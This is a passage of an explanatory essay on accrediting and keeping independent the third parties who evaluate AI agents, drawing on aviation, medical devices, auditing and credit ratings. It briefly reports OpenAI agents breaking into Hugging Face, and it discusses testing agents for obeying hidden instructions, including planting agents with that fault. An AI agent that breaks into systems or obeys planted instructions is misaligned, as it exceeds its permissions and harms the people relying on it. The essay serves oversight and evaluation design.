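- The FAA must approve each person a company selects to act on its behalf, and assign its own advisers to them.
- Companies face penalties if they put pressure on those employees or interfere with their work.
- The FAA may not delegate certain decisions about critical design features until it has reviewed the company's assumptions about how pilots will respond.
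- Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that can change the aircraft's flight path without the pilot's input.

The act also set up a panel of experts to review how manufacturers with this kind of authorisation manage safety. In February 2024 the panel reported that Boeing's reorganisation of its unit had reduced, but not eliminated, managers' opportunities to retaliate against authorised employees.

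The case is weaker evidence against IVOs than against self-certification, because an IVO's staff don't work for the company they assess or depend on it for promotion, and SB 813 forbids the company to control their conclusions. But an outside checker usually knows less than the company's own engineers, and is even less likely to hear about a late change. If an IVO assesses a purchasing agent that can spend $5,000 without approval, and the company later raises the limit to $20,000, SB 813 doesn't require the company to tell the IVO. The 2020 act's rules on disclosure would therefore be at least as useful for AI agents as its rules on pressure.

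## How the checkers are checked

An IVO that wants to test purchasing agents under SB 813 will have to convince a California agency that it knows how. In many older industries, a specialist accreditor makes that judgement and the regulator relies on it. Accreditors assess laboratories and certifiers by reading their documents, interviewing their staff and watching them work.

### What an accreditor does

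The British government has appointed the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) as the single national accreditor. UKAS's *General Principles for the Assessment of Conformity Assessment Bodies* (2021) explains its procedure, which would apply, for example, to a firm that wants to certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI.

The firm applies for a defined scope of work, pays a fee and submits a description of its procedures. UKAS will consider types of work it has never accredited, but may need to run a development project first, which costs more and takes longer. A laboratory that tests whether agents obey hidden instructions would probably be in this position.

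Assessors read the firm's documents and visit its offices, then watch it audit real clients. The firm gives UKAS a list of its upcoming audits, and UKAS chooses which to watch, so the firm can't put forward only its best team. UKAS watches at least two audits before it accredits a certifier of management systems. One is a "stage one" audit, which mainly checks whether the client is ready, and the other is a "stage two" audit, which checks whether the client does what its documents describe. The watched audits must cover at least a quarter of the types of work in the application, or more if the work is high-risk.

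The UKAS assessor doesn't take part in the audit. If the firm's auditors overlook a problem, the assessor tells them afterwards, when the client isn't there. The only exception is an immediate danger to health or safety.

People tend to be more careful when someone is watching, and two audits are a small sample. If one in ten of the firm's audits is poor, two watched audits will both look fine 81% of the time (0.9²), even if the auditors behave as they always do. UKAS would have to watch 29 audits for a 95% chance of seeing at least one poor audit. Old files and complaints partly make up for this, because they come from audits no assessor attended.

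A firm that fails to meet a requirement usually has about 12 weeks to show that it has fixed the problem, according to UKAS. An independent decision-maker within UKAS then decides whether to grant accreditation. Accreditation covers only the activities listed on a public schedule. A bank that receives a certificate should check this schedule, because a firm accredited to certify AI management systems may not be accredited to test agents. Kalkar and colleagues want similar limits for IVOs, so that one designated to evaluate AI tutors in classrooms wouldn't automatically be allowed to assess whether an AI system can carry out cyberattacks.

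UKAS makes its first surveillance visit six months after accrediting a firm. It then checks the firm every year, reassesses it fully every fourth year, and can visit with little or no notice.

If the firm no longer meets the requirements, UKAS can suspend all or part of its accreditation, normally for up to three months, or withdraw it permanently. The firm must then stop issuing accredited certificates for the affected work and tell its customers, and UKAS may make it recall certificates already issued. UKAS sometimes warns the government before imposing a sanction, but the government can't influence the decision.

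### Which standard applies to whom

Accreditors assess each type of checker against a different international standard:

| Standard | Who has to meet it | Example for the purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing and calibration laboratories | A laboratory that stages attacks on the agent |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Certifiers of products, processes and services | A firm that certifies that the agent meets a standard |
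| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Certifiers of management systems | A firm that certifies how the company manages its AI |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Certifiers of AI management systems, in addition to 17021-1 | The same firm, which must show that its auditors understand AI |
| ISO/IEC 17024 | Certifiers of people | A body that certifies individual AI auditors |
| ISO/IEC 17043 | Organisations that run proficiency tests | A provider that sends laboratories agents with known faults |
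| ISO/IEC 17011 | Accreditors | UKAS |

These standards mostly describe what makes an organisation competent and impartial, and don't specify which tests it should use. But ISO/IEC 17025 requires laboratories to validate methods they develop themselves. A laboratory with its own test for hidden instructions would therefore have to show the accreditor that the test suits its purpose, and the accreditor would need an expert to judge the evidence.

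Accreditation for AI has advanced furthest for management systems. UKAS ran a pilot, watching audits in Britain, the United States, China and India. In September 2025, it reported that seven certifiers were close to finishing and another 12 were working on their applications. That November, the British Standards Institution (BSI), a standards and certification body, announced that it had become the first to obtain the accreditation (BSI, 2025). It also had accreditation from the Netherlands, and added an American one in March 2026 (BSI, 2026). The pilot has now ended, and UKAS's ordinary operations team handles new applications, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)*.

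### If every checker needs a checker

The bank trusts a certificate because UKAS accredited the certifier that issued it. Somebody then has to check UKAS, and somebody else has to check that checker. This can't continue forever, so at some point people have to rely on something other than another checker's approval.

Accreditors check one another. A team from other accreditors examines an accreditor against ISO/IEC 17011, partly by watching its assessors at work. The IAF and ILAC networks oversaw these arrangements until January 2026, when a single organisation took over both roles, according to BIPM's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated*. Regional groups of accreditors also need recognition, which they get after a team of independent peers evaluates them, as IAAC's *International recognition* describes for the Americas.

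Peer review avoids an endless chain of checkers by having accreditors check one another. The reviewers know the work well, but the accreditor they criticise this year may review them later. Expelling a member could also make it harder for exporters in that country to get their certificates accepted abroad, which gives reviewers a reason to be lenient. Peers can also share mistaken beliefs. Kalkar and colleagues cite a warning that AI evaluators and the staff of leading developers often move in the same circles and think alike about AI risk. Evaluators who reviewed one another would be unlikely to notice an assumption they all shared.

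The chain can also end with the state. EU law allows each member state only one national accreditor and doesn't let accreditors compete for customers, so laboratories can't shop around for a lenient one. In the United States, several private accreditors compete. A government has powers that private peers lack, and voters and courts can hold it responsible. But it may not understand the technology, and it may not want to close a checker that a large local employer depends on. California will designate IVOs itself, and its agency will face both difficulties.

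Checkers could also be required to pay for their mistakes. If a laboratory had to compensate a bank for losses caused by a careless test, it would have a reason to be careful whether or not anyone inspected it, and its insurer might inspect it too. But a lawsuit takes years, and the bank has to prove that the laboratory was careless and that this caused the loss. A small laboratory could go bankrupt after one large claim. Courts also need some idea of what a careful laboratory would have done, which is hard to establish when there is no agreed method.

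Finally, checkers can publish their evidence for anyone to examine. Website security relies partly on this approach. Major browsers expect the certificates that identify websites to appear in public logs, so a bank can look for certificates that others have obtained in its name. Accreditation is much less open. UKAS publishes schedules and sanctions but keeps what it learns during an assessment confidential, including the fact that a firm has applied. A laboratory that tests AI agents would also want to keep the attacks it currently uses secret, so that developers can't train their agents on them.

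Adding more checkers can catch more errors, but it may not reveal a flaw in the standard they all use. If a laboratory, its accreditor and the accreditor's peers each had an independent 80% chance of noticing an error, only 0.8% of errors would get past all three (0.2³). But if the standard prescribes a useless test, all three may correctly confirm that the laboratory carried it out as written.

The best protection against shared mistakes is evidence that doesn't come from the checkers, such as banks' records of their losses. If approved agents lost as much per thousand orders as similar unapproved ones, the approval would be worth very little, even if every checker had a valid accreditation. This evidence is available only after people have lost money, and only if banks share their figures. As in a regulatory market, it is also of little use for rare disasters.

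### The PIP breast implants

A checker can follow the rules and still discover very little, as the case of the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) showed. PIP sold silicone breast implants in Europe with the CE mark, which indicates that a product meets EU requirements. For devices as risky as implants, a manufacturer needed approval from a notified body, a private organisation designated by a member state to do these checks. PIP chose TÜV Rheinland, a German firm.

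TÜV Rheinland assessed PIP's quality system and reviewed the implants' design file, which described a medical-grade gel. It made eight visits to the company between 1998 and 2008, all announced in advance. It didn't look at PIP's business records or have the implants tested.

PIP was filling most of its implants with a cheaper, unapproved industrial silicone. Staff hid the evidence before inspections. In March 2010, after surgeons had reported an unusual number of ruptures, French health inspectors visited the factory and uncovered the fraud. By then, hundreds of thousands of women around the world had PIP implants. The company's founder later received a four-year prison sentence.

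Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed in 2012, sued TÜV Rheinland for 40,000 euros. She argued that TÜV Rheinland would have discovered the fraud if it had looked at delivery notes and invoices, which would have shown that PIP wasn't buying enough approved gel for the number of implants it made.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's Court of Justice what the law required. In February 2017 the EU court held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine the manufacturer's business records. But if the notified body had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The court also held that the law existed partly to protect patients, and let national courts decide when a notified body that failed in its duties had to compensate patients.

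National courts then ruled differently. The German court rejected Schmitt's claim later that year because TÜV Rheinland had received no warning signs that required it to investigate further. In another case in 2020, the same court accepted that patients could in principle sue a notified body for negligence. In France, the Paris Court of Appeal found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. A lawyer advising an AI laboratory could therefore draw quite different conclusions from the same eight visits, depending on the country.

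The ruling is hard on patients, but if notified bodies had to look for fraud in every case, each audit would take much longer, and honest manufacturers would pay for it. The old rules were weak because they let the notified body decide whether to look for fraud. TÜV Rheinland had to investigate if it saw warning signs, but announced visits reveal few of them when a company hides its barrels.

### How the EU tightened the rules

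In 2013, the European Commission introduced closer supervision of notified bodies and recommended unannounced audits at least once every three years. A 2017 regulation on medical devices, which took effect in 2021, includes almost exactly the checks Schmitt had argued for. Notified bodies must audit manufacturers every year and make an unannounced visit at least once every five years, during which they must test a sample of devices. For the riskiest devices, they must also, where appropriate, check whether the quantity of materials bought matches the quantity of finished products.

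The regulation also made it harder to become a notified body. A national authority still decides, but experts from the Commission and other member states take part in the assessment. This makes it less likely that one country will attract business by designating weak firms.

The stricter rules created a shortage of notified bodies. When the regulation took effect, only about 20 were designated under it, compared with more than 50 under the old law. In 2023, with many manufacturers still waiting for an assessment, the EU postponed its deadlines for older devices to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk. Patients therefore waited longer for the protection the new rules were meant to provide.

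For AI agents, the most useful lesson is to compare records from different sources. An auditor who checks only the purchasing agent's own log sees only what the company or the agent wrote. The bank keeps separate payment records, and any payment that appears in them but not in the log needs an explanation. Comparing the two takes no knowledge of AI, and the same method would have caught PIP.

### Notified bodies under the AI Act

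The AI Act also uses notified bodies, but only for some products. Among the high-risk uses listed in the Act itself, only some biometric systems may need one. Providers of the other listed systems assess their own systems. Products that already need a notified body under other EU laws, such as medical devices, continue to use that route. A purchasing agent wouldn't normally need a notified body.

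Even a provider of biometric systems can assess itself if it fully applies harmonised standards. If those standards don't exist, it has to use a notified body. Delays in writing the standards could therefore increase the demand for notified bodies before there are enough of them.

There are still few checkers. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* reports that BSI began piloting an assessment for high-risk biometric systems in October 2026, while it works towards designation. The pilot covers remote identification, some systems that sort people into categories, and emotion recognition. Until a member state designates BSI, a company can use the service to prepare for the official assessment but not to satisfy the law. The Dutch accreditor accredited DEKRA, a German testing company, for the same three kinds of system in March, but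 DEKRA hasn't announced a designation either.

Both firms have more time than they expected, because the EU has postponed the high-risk duties for these systems until 2 December 2027. The delay also gives the standards bodies time to finish the standards. But a company that wants certainty today can buy only a voluntary assessment, and might have to repeat some of the work once the official procedure is available.

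The Act, as the EU adopted it in 2024, gives notified bodies some powers that would have helped with PIP. They can examine the technical documentation and the data used for training and testing. If they aren't satisfied with the provider's tests, they must run their own where feasible. They can also get access to the model and its parameters, but only if this is necessary and other reasonable means have proved insufficient.

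Follow-up checks are weaker for AI systems than for medical devices. The Act requires periodic audits of the provider's quality system but not unannounced visits, and the notified body can choose whether to test the AI system again during an audit. A provider could pass its first assessment with one model and later switch to a cheaper one. The provider must report such a change, as PIP should have done, but an auditor who only reads documents might not notice an unreported one.

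### What inspections of financial auditors reveal

The United States checks its financial auditors by redoing parts of their work. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The board inspects firms every year if they audit more than 100 public companies, and at least once every three years if they audit fewer.

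Its inspectors choose some of a firm's completed audits and examine the parts most likely to contain mistakes, such as how the auditors checked the client's revenue. They read the working papers and question the people who did the work. In the most serious kind of deficiency, the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it.

In its 2024 inspections, the PCAOB found that 39% of the audits it reviewed lacked sufficient evidence, down from 46% in 2023. At the four largest American firms, the rate fell from 26% to 20%. These firms still had deficient audits despite having the licences, trained staff, written procedures and decades of experience that an accreditor would look for.

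A deficient audit doesn't necessarily mean that the company's accounts are false. An auditor may fail to count the stock in a warehouse even though the company's figure is correct. The 39% rate also can't be applied to all audits, because the PCAOB selects many of the audits it inspects for their risk. Suppose a firm carries out 1,000 audits, of which 100 are risky. If half of the risky audits and 10% of the other 900 are deficient, the firm's true rate is 14%. But if inspectors pick 40 risky audits and ten ordinary ones, they will find deficiencies in about 21 of the 50, or 42%.

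A falling deficiency rate is also hard to interpret, because auditors may have improved, inspectors may have chosen easier cases, or firms may have learned where inspectors look. At KPMG, former PCAOB staff who had joined the firm obtained confidential lists of the audits due for inspection, and employees revised some of the working papers before the inspectors arrived. The firm paid a 50-million-dollar penalty in 2019.

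The PCAOB also doesn't publish its criticisms of a firm's quality control if the firm deals with them within 12 months. This encourages firms to fix problems, but it means investors don't learn about them.

The Securities and Exchange Commission oversees the PCAOB, appoints its board, and approves its budget and rules. Congress can change or abolish both bodies. In May 2025, the House of Representatives voted to close the PCAOB and give its work to the commission, but the Senate dropped the provision.

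Kalkar and colleagues propose a similar system for IVOs. The oversight body would re-examine a mix of evaluations: some chosen at random, some with serious consequences and some that had drawn credible complaints. It would accept each one, accept it with corrections or find it materially deficient. An IVO whose conclusions lacked enough support would have to redo the analysis or run more tests at its own expense. An IVO with serious or repeated failures would get no new work while the body reviewed its designation.

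The body should publish the results for the random sample separately, because only that sample can show how often IVOs make mistakes overall. The inspections would also need people who can question the test itself, because IVOs will mostly choose their own methods. PCAOB inspectors, by contrast, can compare an audit with detailed standards that auditors have used for years.

### Certifying people, methods or firms

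The British government considered which part of AI assurance, its term for checking and communicating whether AI systems are trustworthy, was ready for formal approval. *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, estimates that the industry had 524 companies in the UK and employed about 12,500 people. But buyers couldn't easily tell which services were good. Existing certificates for individuals were of uncertain quality, and none came from a UKAS-accredited organisation. The roadmap also cites a report that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm.

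DSIT compared three approaches. The government could support certificates or a professional register for people who check AI. It could support a quality mark for particular procedures, such as a test for bias. Or it could rely on UKAS to accredit whole firms.

Certifying procedures would appeal to a bank because two firms that followed the same certified procedure would produce comparable results, but DSIT thought it was too early. Many of the relevant standards were new and few firms used them, so a certificate might suggest a consensus that didn't exist. Certification could also make firms reluctant to improve a method, since they might have to get it certified again. DSIT also worried about cost. In computer security, certification under the Common Criteria took an average of six months to a year, and the expense kept many firms out.

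Accrediting firms was difficult because their services differ so much. A company that reviews policies needs different staff and equipment from one that attacks models, and DSIT doubted that one set of requirements could fit every firm. It thought accredited certification of management systems was probably the most practical option for firms in the near term, but expected it to have a limited effect while standards were scarce.

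DSIT decided that certifying or registering individual professionals had the most potential in the near term, although it thought it was too early for a regulated body and professional standard. Skills such as statistics, security testing and interviewing remain useful when methods change, and an employer can use a certificate when hiring even without agreement on the best test for hidden instructions. But a skilled person can still apply a bad method very well, as the forensic examiners did with bite marks.

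The decision also fit the government's earlier research on other industries. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023) found that certification was consistently one of the last parts of a governance system to mature, after principles, standards and ways of checking. It still recommended discussing certification early, so that the parts could develop together.

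Accountants already have some of what DSIT wants. According to *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025), from the professional accountancy body ICAEW, an existing international assurance standard, ISAE 3000, can apply to AI, though there is still debate about whether it is enough. The standard covers how to plan the work, gather evidence and report a conclusion, but not how many staged attacks to use on an agent.

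The UK government launched a consortium in June 2026 with BCS, the professional body for computing (Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026)). In its first year, the consortium is supposed to write a voluntary code of ethics, describe the skills different jobs require, and map the information checkers need from their clients. A professional certificate would come later, probably for AI auditors first, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026). techUK, a trade association, leads the consortium's industry group, so companies that build and buy AI will have a say in what counts as a competent checker.

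Private certifiers have moved faster. UKAS has extended the accreditation of PECB, a company that certifies professionals, to cover its certification of people who lead audits against ISO/IEC 42001. In 2025, DSIT couldn't find any accredited certificates for individual auditors. They now exist, but only for auditing how companies manage AI.

DSIT also promised an 11 million pound fund for new methods of checking AI, with applications due to open in spring 2026. *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026), an entry in a policy database run by the OECD, listed the fund as active in July. If the fund produces methods that work, the case for certifying procedures will be stronger.

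### Testing the testers

A governance body can find out whether a laboratory detects faults even before there is an agreed method for detecting them. In a proficiency test, an outside organisation gives several laboratories the same sample and compares their results with the known correct answer. Medical laboratories do this with blood samples. To test laboratories that check purchasing agents, the organisation could build an agent that obeys hidden instructions in some situations, let each laboratory examine it using any method, and see which ones notice.

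Kalkar and colleagues recommend such tests for AI evaluators, run by providers that meet ISO/IEC 17043. Where possible, they would include the tests in ordinary work so that evaluators didn't know which cases were real. This avoids the main weakness of watching an audit, but it is harder to arrange because a laboratory may get suspicious of an unknown client with an odd agent. A real company would probably have to agree to submit the faulty agent as its own.

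A test with few planted faults can also pass a poor laboratory or fail a good one by chance. Suppose a laboratory must find at least nine of ten planted faults to pass. If its chances of finding each fault are independent, a poor laboratory that finds 60% of faults will still pass about 5% of the time, while a good one that finds 95% will fail about 9% of the time. Repeating the test every year would make either mistake less likely to last. The provider should also include some agents without faults, or a laboratory could pass by rejecting every agent.

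Proficiency tests can only contain faults that somebody has thought of. A laboratory may find every hidden instruction in the test and still miss a new kind of attack, so the test provider would have to keep adding faults from real incidents. That requires companies to report incidents in enough detail for someone to reproduce them.

Nobody offers a complete scheme for accrediting or certifying AI evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues write that neither the criteria nor the institutions for this exist yet. People and firms that audit management systems can be accredited for ISO/IEC 42001, but this accreditation doesn't cover those who test what an agent does. Some companies fill the gap themselves. For example, the company behind the AIUC-1 agent standard accredits its own auditors.

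## Independence from the company being checked

A laboratory that finds every planted fault in a proficiency test may still be lenient with a real client, because the client chose it and can choose another laboratory next year. Independence has several parts, although people often describe a checker as either independent or not. For example, a checker can be free to publish whatever it concludes and still depend on the company for all of its evidence.

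### Six parts that can come apart

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes reports on the risks its models pose. Its February 2026 report argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. The review had some parts of independence and lacked others:

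| Part of independence | What a company can do if it controls this | METR's review |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the checker | Pick a lenient one | Anthropic agreed to work with METR |
| Who pays | Make the fee depend on a good report | METR has said it takes no payment from AI companies for evaluations, though it has accepted free model access and computing credits |
| Who sets the scope | Leave out whatever is likely to fail | METR reviewed an argument that Anthropic had written |
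| Who controls access | Hold back evidence | Anthropic supplied the non-public material |
| Who may publish | Suppress or soften the findings | METR published an unfavourable verdict |
| Who employs the checker next | Reward a good report with more work or a job | Anthropic decides whether to invite METR back |

An unfavourable verdict is good evidence that Anthropic did not control METR's conclusions. It is weaker evidence that METR saw everything it needed. In an earlier review of a different Anthropic report, METR had to assume that the company was answering many of its questions in good faith.

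METR (2026) published two versions of its review, one covering the report as first received and the other accounting for changes that METR expected Anthropic to make. METR recommends the original version to readers. If it had published only the updated version, readers would have seen a milder review and not learned how much the report had needed to change.

The last part, who employs the checker next, can influence a report even if nobody applies pressure. OpenAI chose METR and Redwood Research to investigate how its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, the researchers planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. OpenAI redacted non-public information from their report, and the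 researchers edited its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to the company's comments.

METR and Redwood stood by their findings and said that, apart from the redactions, they had removed nothing important to their conclusions. But they also said they had worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this had affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. Their concern was partly public-spirited, since a harsher report might have meant no outside investigation next time. A checker that wanted to keep a paying client would have had the same reason to soften its report.

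Kalkar and colleagues want individual evaluators to withdraw from an assessment if they or their immediate family hold shares in the company. They would also forbid independent verification organizations (IVOs) to sell advice or repairs to companies they evaluate, as US law already forbids financial auditors to sell certain other services to their clients. California's AB 1405 has some similar rules but lets companies choose their own auditors.

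### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on what happens when companies can no longer choose who checks them comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment that the researchers ran with the state's pollution regulator.

Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited in three different seasons, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. The system already had safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. An auditor who filed false reports could lose its certification.

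Nobody involved thought the system worked. Auditors and people at the plants told the researchers that an audit report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about 200 to 300 dollars), while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. At the lower prices, some auditors were probably inventing their measurements.

Duflo and her colleagues started with 633 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the two largest cities in Gujarat, and randomly assigned half to a treatment group. They then removed plants that turned out not to need an audit. That left 473 plants, mostly textile factories, with 233 in the treatment group and 240 in the control group. Control plants kept hiring and paying their own auditors.

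**The treatment.** For the treatment group, the researchers changed four things:

- They randomly assigned an auditor to each plant, and the plant had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning the plant, typically about ten days after the audit. They measured the same pollutants at the same places.
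- In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched these "backchecks". The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

**False reports.** The colleges also took readings at a sample of control plants, so the researchers could see how accurate ordinary audits were. Auditors reported that only 7% of control plants exceeded the legal limit for suspended particulate matter, or fine dust, but the colleges found that 59% did. The auditors also put a suspicious 73% of plants just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, while the colleges found only 19% there.

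Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings at control plants as within the limit. The treatment reduced this by about 80%, to roughly 5%. For dust, however, auditors still reported 39% of treatment plants as just below the limit, while the backchecks found 14%.

Some audit firms worked for both groups at once, and the same firm reported more honestly when it didn't depend on the plant, so the improvement didn't come only from better firms joining the scheme. Higher pay can't easily explain it either. Duflo and her colleagues estimate that proper measurements cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than its usual practice, while the treatment paid on average only 21,000 rupees more.

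About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants. Average pollution in the treatment group had fallen by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the usual spread between readings, and the dirtiest plants had made the largest cuts. These plants had reason to worry about an honest report, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about one plant in ten.

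The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and her colleagues have some evidence that the accuracy bonus helped, but it didn't come from random assignment. They argue that the changes depend on one another. If plants can still choose their auditors, an auditor benefits from being known as lenient, however often someone rechecks the readings. If nobody rechecks them, a plant can bribe an auditor it didn't choose.

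### What carries over to AI agents

The Gujarat auditors had certificates, limits on their workload and compulsory rotation, and they still filed false reports. A state that relies on similar rules for AI auditors should expect false reports too, as long as companies choose and pay their own auditors. It should also set a realistic fee, because an auditor who charges less than the required testing costs probably didn't do that testing.

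The backchecks are harder to copy because they relied on an agreed way to measure dust. Everyone in Gujarat accepted it, and the auditors and colleges used the same equipment and standard procedures. If an auditor reported 140 milligrams per cubic metre and a college found 300 ten days later, the plant might have had an unusual week. But an auditor whose readings were always too low was clearly doing something wrong.

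If an auditor reports that a purchasing agent follows 2% of hidden instructions and a second laboratory finds 12%, the auditor may have been lenient, or the second laboratory may have thought of better attacks. A bonus for matching the second laboratory's result could therefore do harm. A skilled auditor who found 12% when the second laboratory found 2% would lose the bonus despite being right. Auditors would soon learn to use whatever attacks they expected the second laboratory to use.

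Some claims about agents have an agreed measurement. A backchecker can compare the auditor's count of payments above 5,000 dollars with the bank's records, or rerun the auditor's attacks on a stored copy of the agent. It can also give auditors agents with planted faults. These methods would catch an auditor who invented results or skipped the work, as many did in Gujarat, but they wouldn't show whether an honest auditor had chosen the right attacks.

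Random assignment also works better with many companies and many auditors. In the first year, 42 audit firms worked for the plants in Gujarat. Thousands of companies may use similar purchasing agents, so a lottery would suit them well. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, and few outsiders can assess them. A lottery between two or three evaluators who all know the developer would therefore change much less.

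Finally, plants cleaned up because they expected the regulator to act on what it learned. SB 813 gives California no comparable power to punish a developer whose agent gets a bad report. More honest audits might still help banks and other buyers, but a developer that could ignore a bad report would have less reason to fix the agent.

### Shopping for a favourable report

A company can get a misleading report from honest auditors by consulting several and showing only the best report, as an agent's owner can under the blockchain standard ERC-8004. If each auditor wrongly passes an unsafe agent 10% of the time and their errors are independent, a company that consults five will get at least one pass for an unsafe agent 41% of the time (1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 0.41).

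Certificates are much less informative when companies can try several auditors until one passes their agent. Suppose 100 companies have one agent each, 20 of the agents are unsafe, and each auditor always passes safe agents but has a 10% chance of passing an unsafe one. If each company consults one auditor, about two unsafe agents will get a certificate, or 2% of all certified agents. If each company with an unsafe agent keeps trying until it gets a pass or has consulted five auditors, about eight will, or 9% of the total, even though the auditors are just as accurate.

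The same five audits would be very useful to the bank if it could see all the results:

| Rule | Chance that an unsafe agent passes |
|---|---|
| The company shows the best of five reports | 41% |
| One assigned auditor decides | 10% |
| At least three of five auditors must pass the agent | 0.9% |
| All five must pass it | 0.001% |

Requiring all five auditors to pass an agent would reject many safe agents, even though it looks like the safest rule. If each auditor wrongly fails a safe agent 5% of the time, a safe agent has a 23% chance of failing at least one of the five audits. The three-out-of-five rule would reject it only about 0.1% of the time.

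These figures assume that the auditors' errors are independent. If all five auditors use the same flawed test, consulting more of them doesn't help the company or protect the bank. A company that has heard of a lenient auditor can also go to that auditor first.

The price of audits limits shopping for a pass to some extent. If a company with an unsafe agent keeps commissioning audits until it passes one or has tried five, it will pay for about four on average. That is a serious expense at 300,000 dollars per audit, but not at 2,000. Requiring auditors to register every audit before they start, and to publish that it took place, would be a cheap remedy. If a company then showed the bank only the one audit it had passed out of five, the bank could ask about the other four.

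### Credit ratings before 2008

Banks shopped in this way for credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. They bundled home loans into securities and paid rating agencies to grade how likely the securities were to repay investors. The US government had designated the agencies, and many investors relied on their grades. If one agency refused to rate a security AAA, the top grade, the bank could try another, as Kalkar and colleagues describe. Many securities backed by risky loans got top grades and collapsed when house prices fell.

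Two 2011 studies cited by Duflo and colleagues suggest that commercial pressure affected these grades. Griffin and Tang found that, within one agency, the team monitoring existing securities made more accurate judgements than the more business-oriented team that rated new ones. The gap between the two teams also predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the one paid by companies had more business to lose.

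In 2008, New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with the rating agencies under which banks had to pay upfront for ratings. An agency that is paid in advance has less to lose by giving a bad grade. But the agreement covered only payment. Banks still chose which agency to use, so an agency that gave a bad grade could lose the work of rating the bank's next security.

The agencies' official status didn't protect investors from any of this, and may have made them more trusting. California's list of designated IVOs could have the same effect if each company picks its own IVO from the list.

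### AIUC-1

AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents, combines several of these roles in one company. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-funded start-up, launched it in 2025. Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, describes the standard in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*.

The standard has more than 50 controls, grouped under safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. They cover some of the risks that worry a bank, such as hidden instructions and unauthorised actions. An accredited auditor collects evidence and writes a report once a year, and AIUC tests the agent itself every quarter. The accounting and security firm Schellman was the first auditor AIUC accredited.

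This certificate is more useful to a bank than one that covers only how a company manages its AI, because someone has tested an agent. The quarterly tests also help, since agents change quickly. But the certificate reflects only the annual audit, so Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results too. He also warns that a company can satisfy some of the safety and society controls with documents alone.

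A company seeking AIUC-1 certification has a lot of control over how it is checked. The standard doesn't define "AI agent", so the company decides which of its products to submit, and with which tools and data. A company with two purchasing agents could certify the one with a $500 limit and advertise the certificate beside the one with a $5,000 limit. The company also chooses its auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business.

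AIUC's position is more unusual because it writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates, and sells the insurance that certification makes available. Zack Korman, a critic whom Zeltser cites, argues that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. AIUC earns more if more companies get certified, and no outside accreditor checks its decisions. Zeltser compares AIUC to the credit rating agencies.

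AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict. If a certified agent causes a loss, AIUC bears some of the cost. The rating agencies did not have to do this when a AAA security collapsed. Underwriters Laboratories is a good precedent for the founders' argument. It began testing electrical goods in the 1890s with support from fire insurers, who had an interest in preventing fires.

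How well this works depends on how much of the loss AIUC has to pay. Suppose, using invented numbers, that AIUC earns 50,000 dollars a year from certifying and insuring an agent, and its policy pays at most 1 million dollars. If the agent has a 10% chance each year of causing a loss that large, AIUC can expect to pay out 100,000 dollars a year and would lose money by certifying it. If the chance is 2%, AIUC can expect to pay out 20,000 dollars a year and would make money.

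The policy would pay at most 1 million dollars, so AIUC would have no more reason to prevent a loss of 50 million than a loss of 1 million. Passing some of the risk to other insurers would weaken the incentive further, as would certifying agents without insuring them. The incentive also applies only to losses that the policy covers. If the policy protects the agent's owner but not the owner's suppliers, AIUC loses nothing when the agent cancels an order for 200 chairs after a small seller has shipped them.

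The founders' argument is therefore reasonable for moderate losses that happen often enough to affect AIUC's profits, but weak for rare disasters and harm to outsiders. AIUC could strengthen the argument by publishing how often certified agents lead to claims, compared with similar agents that failed certification or never applied for it.

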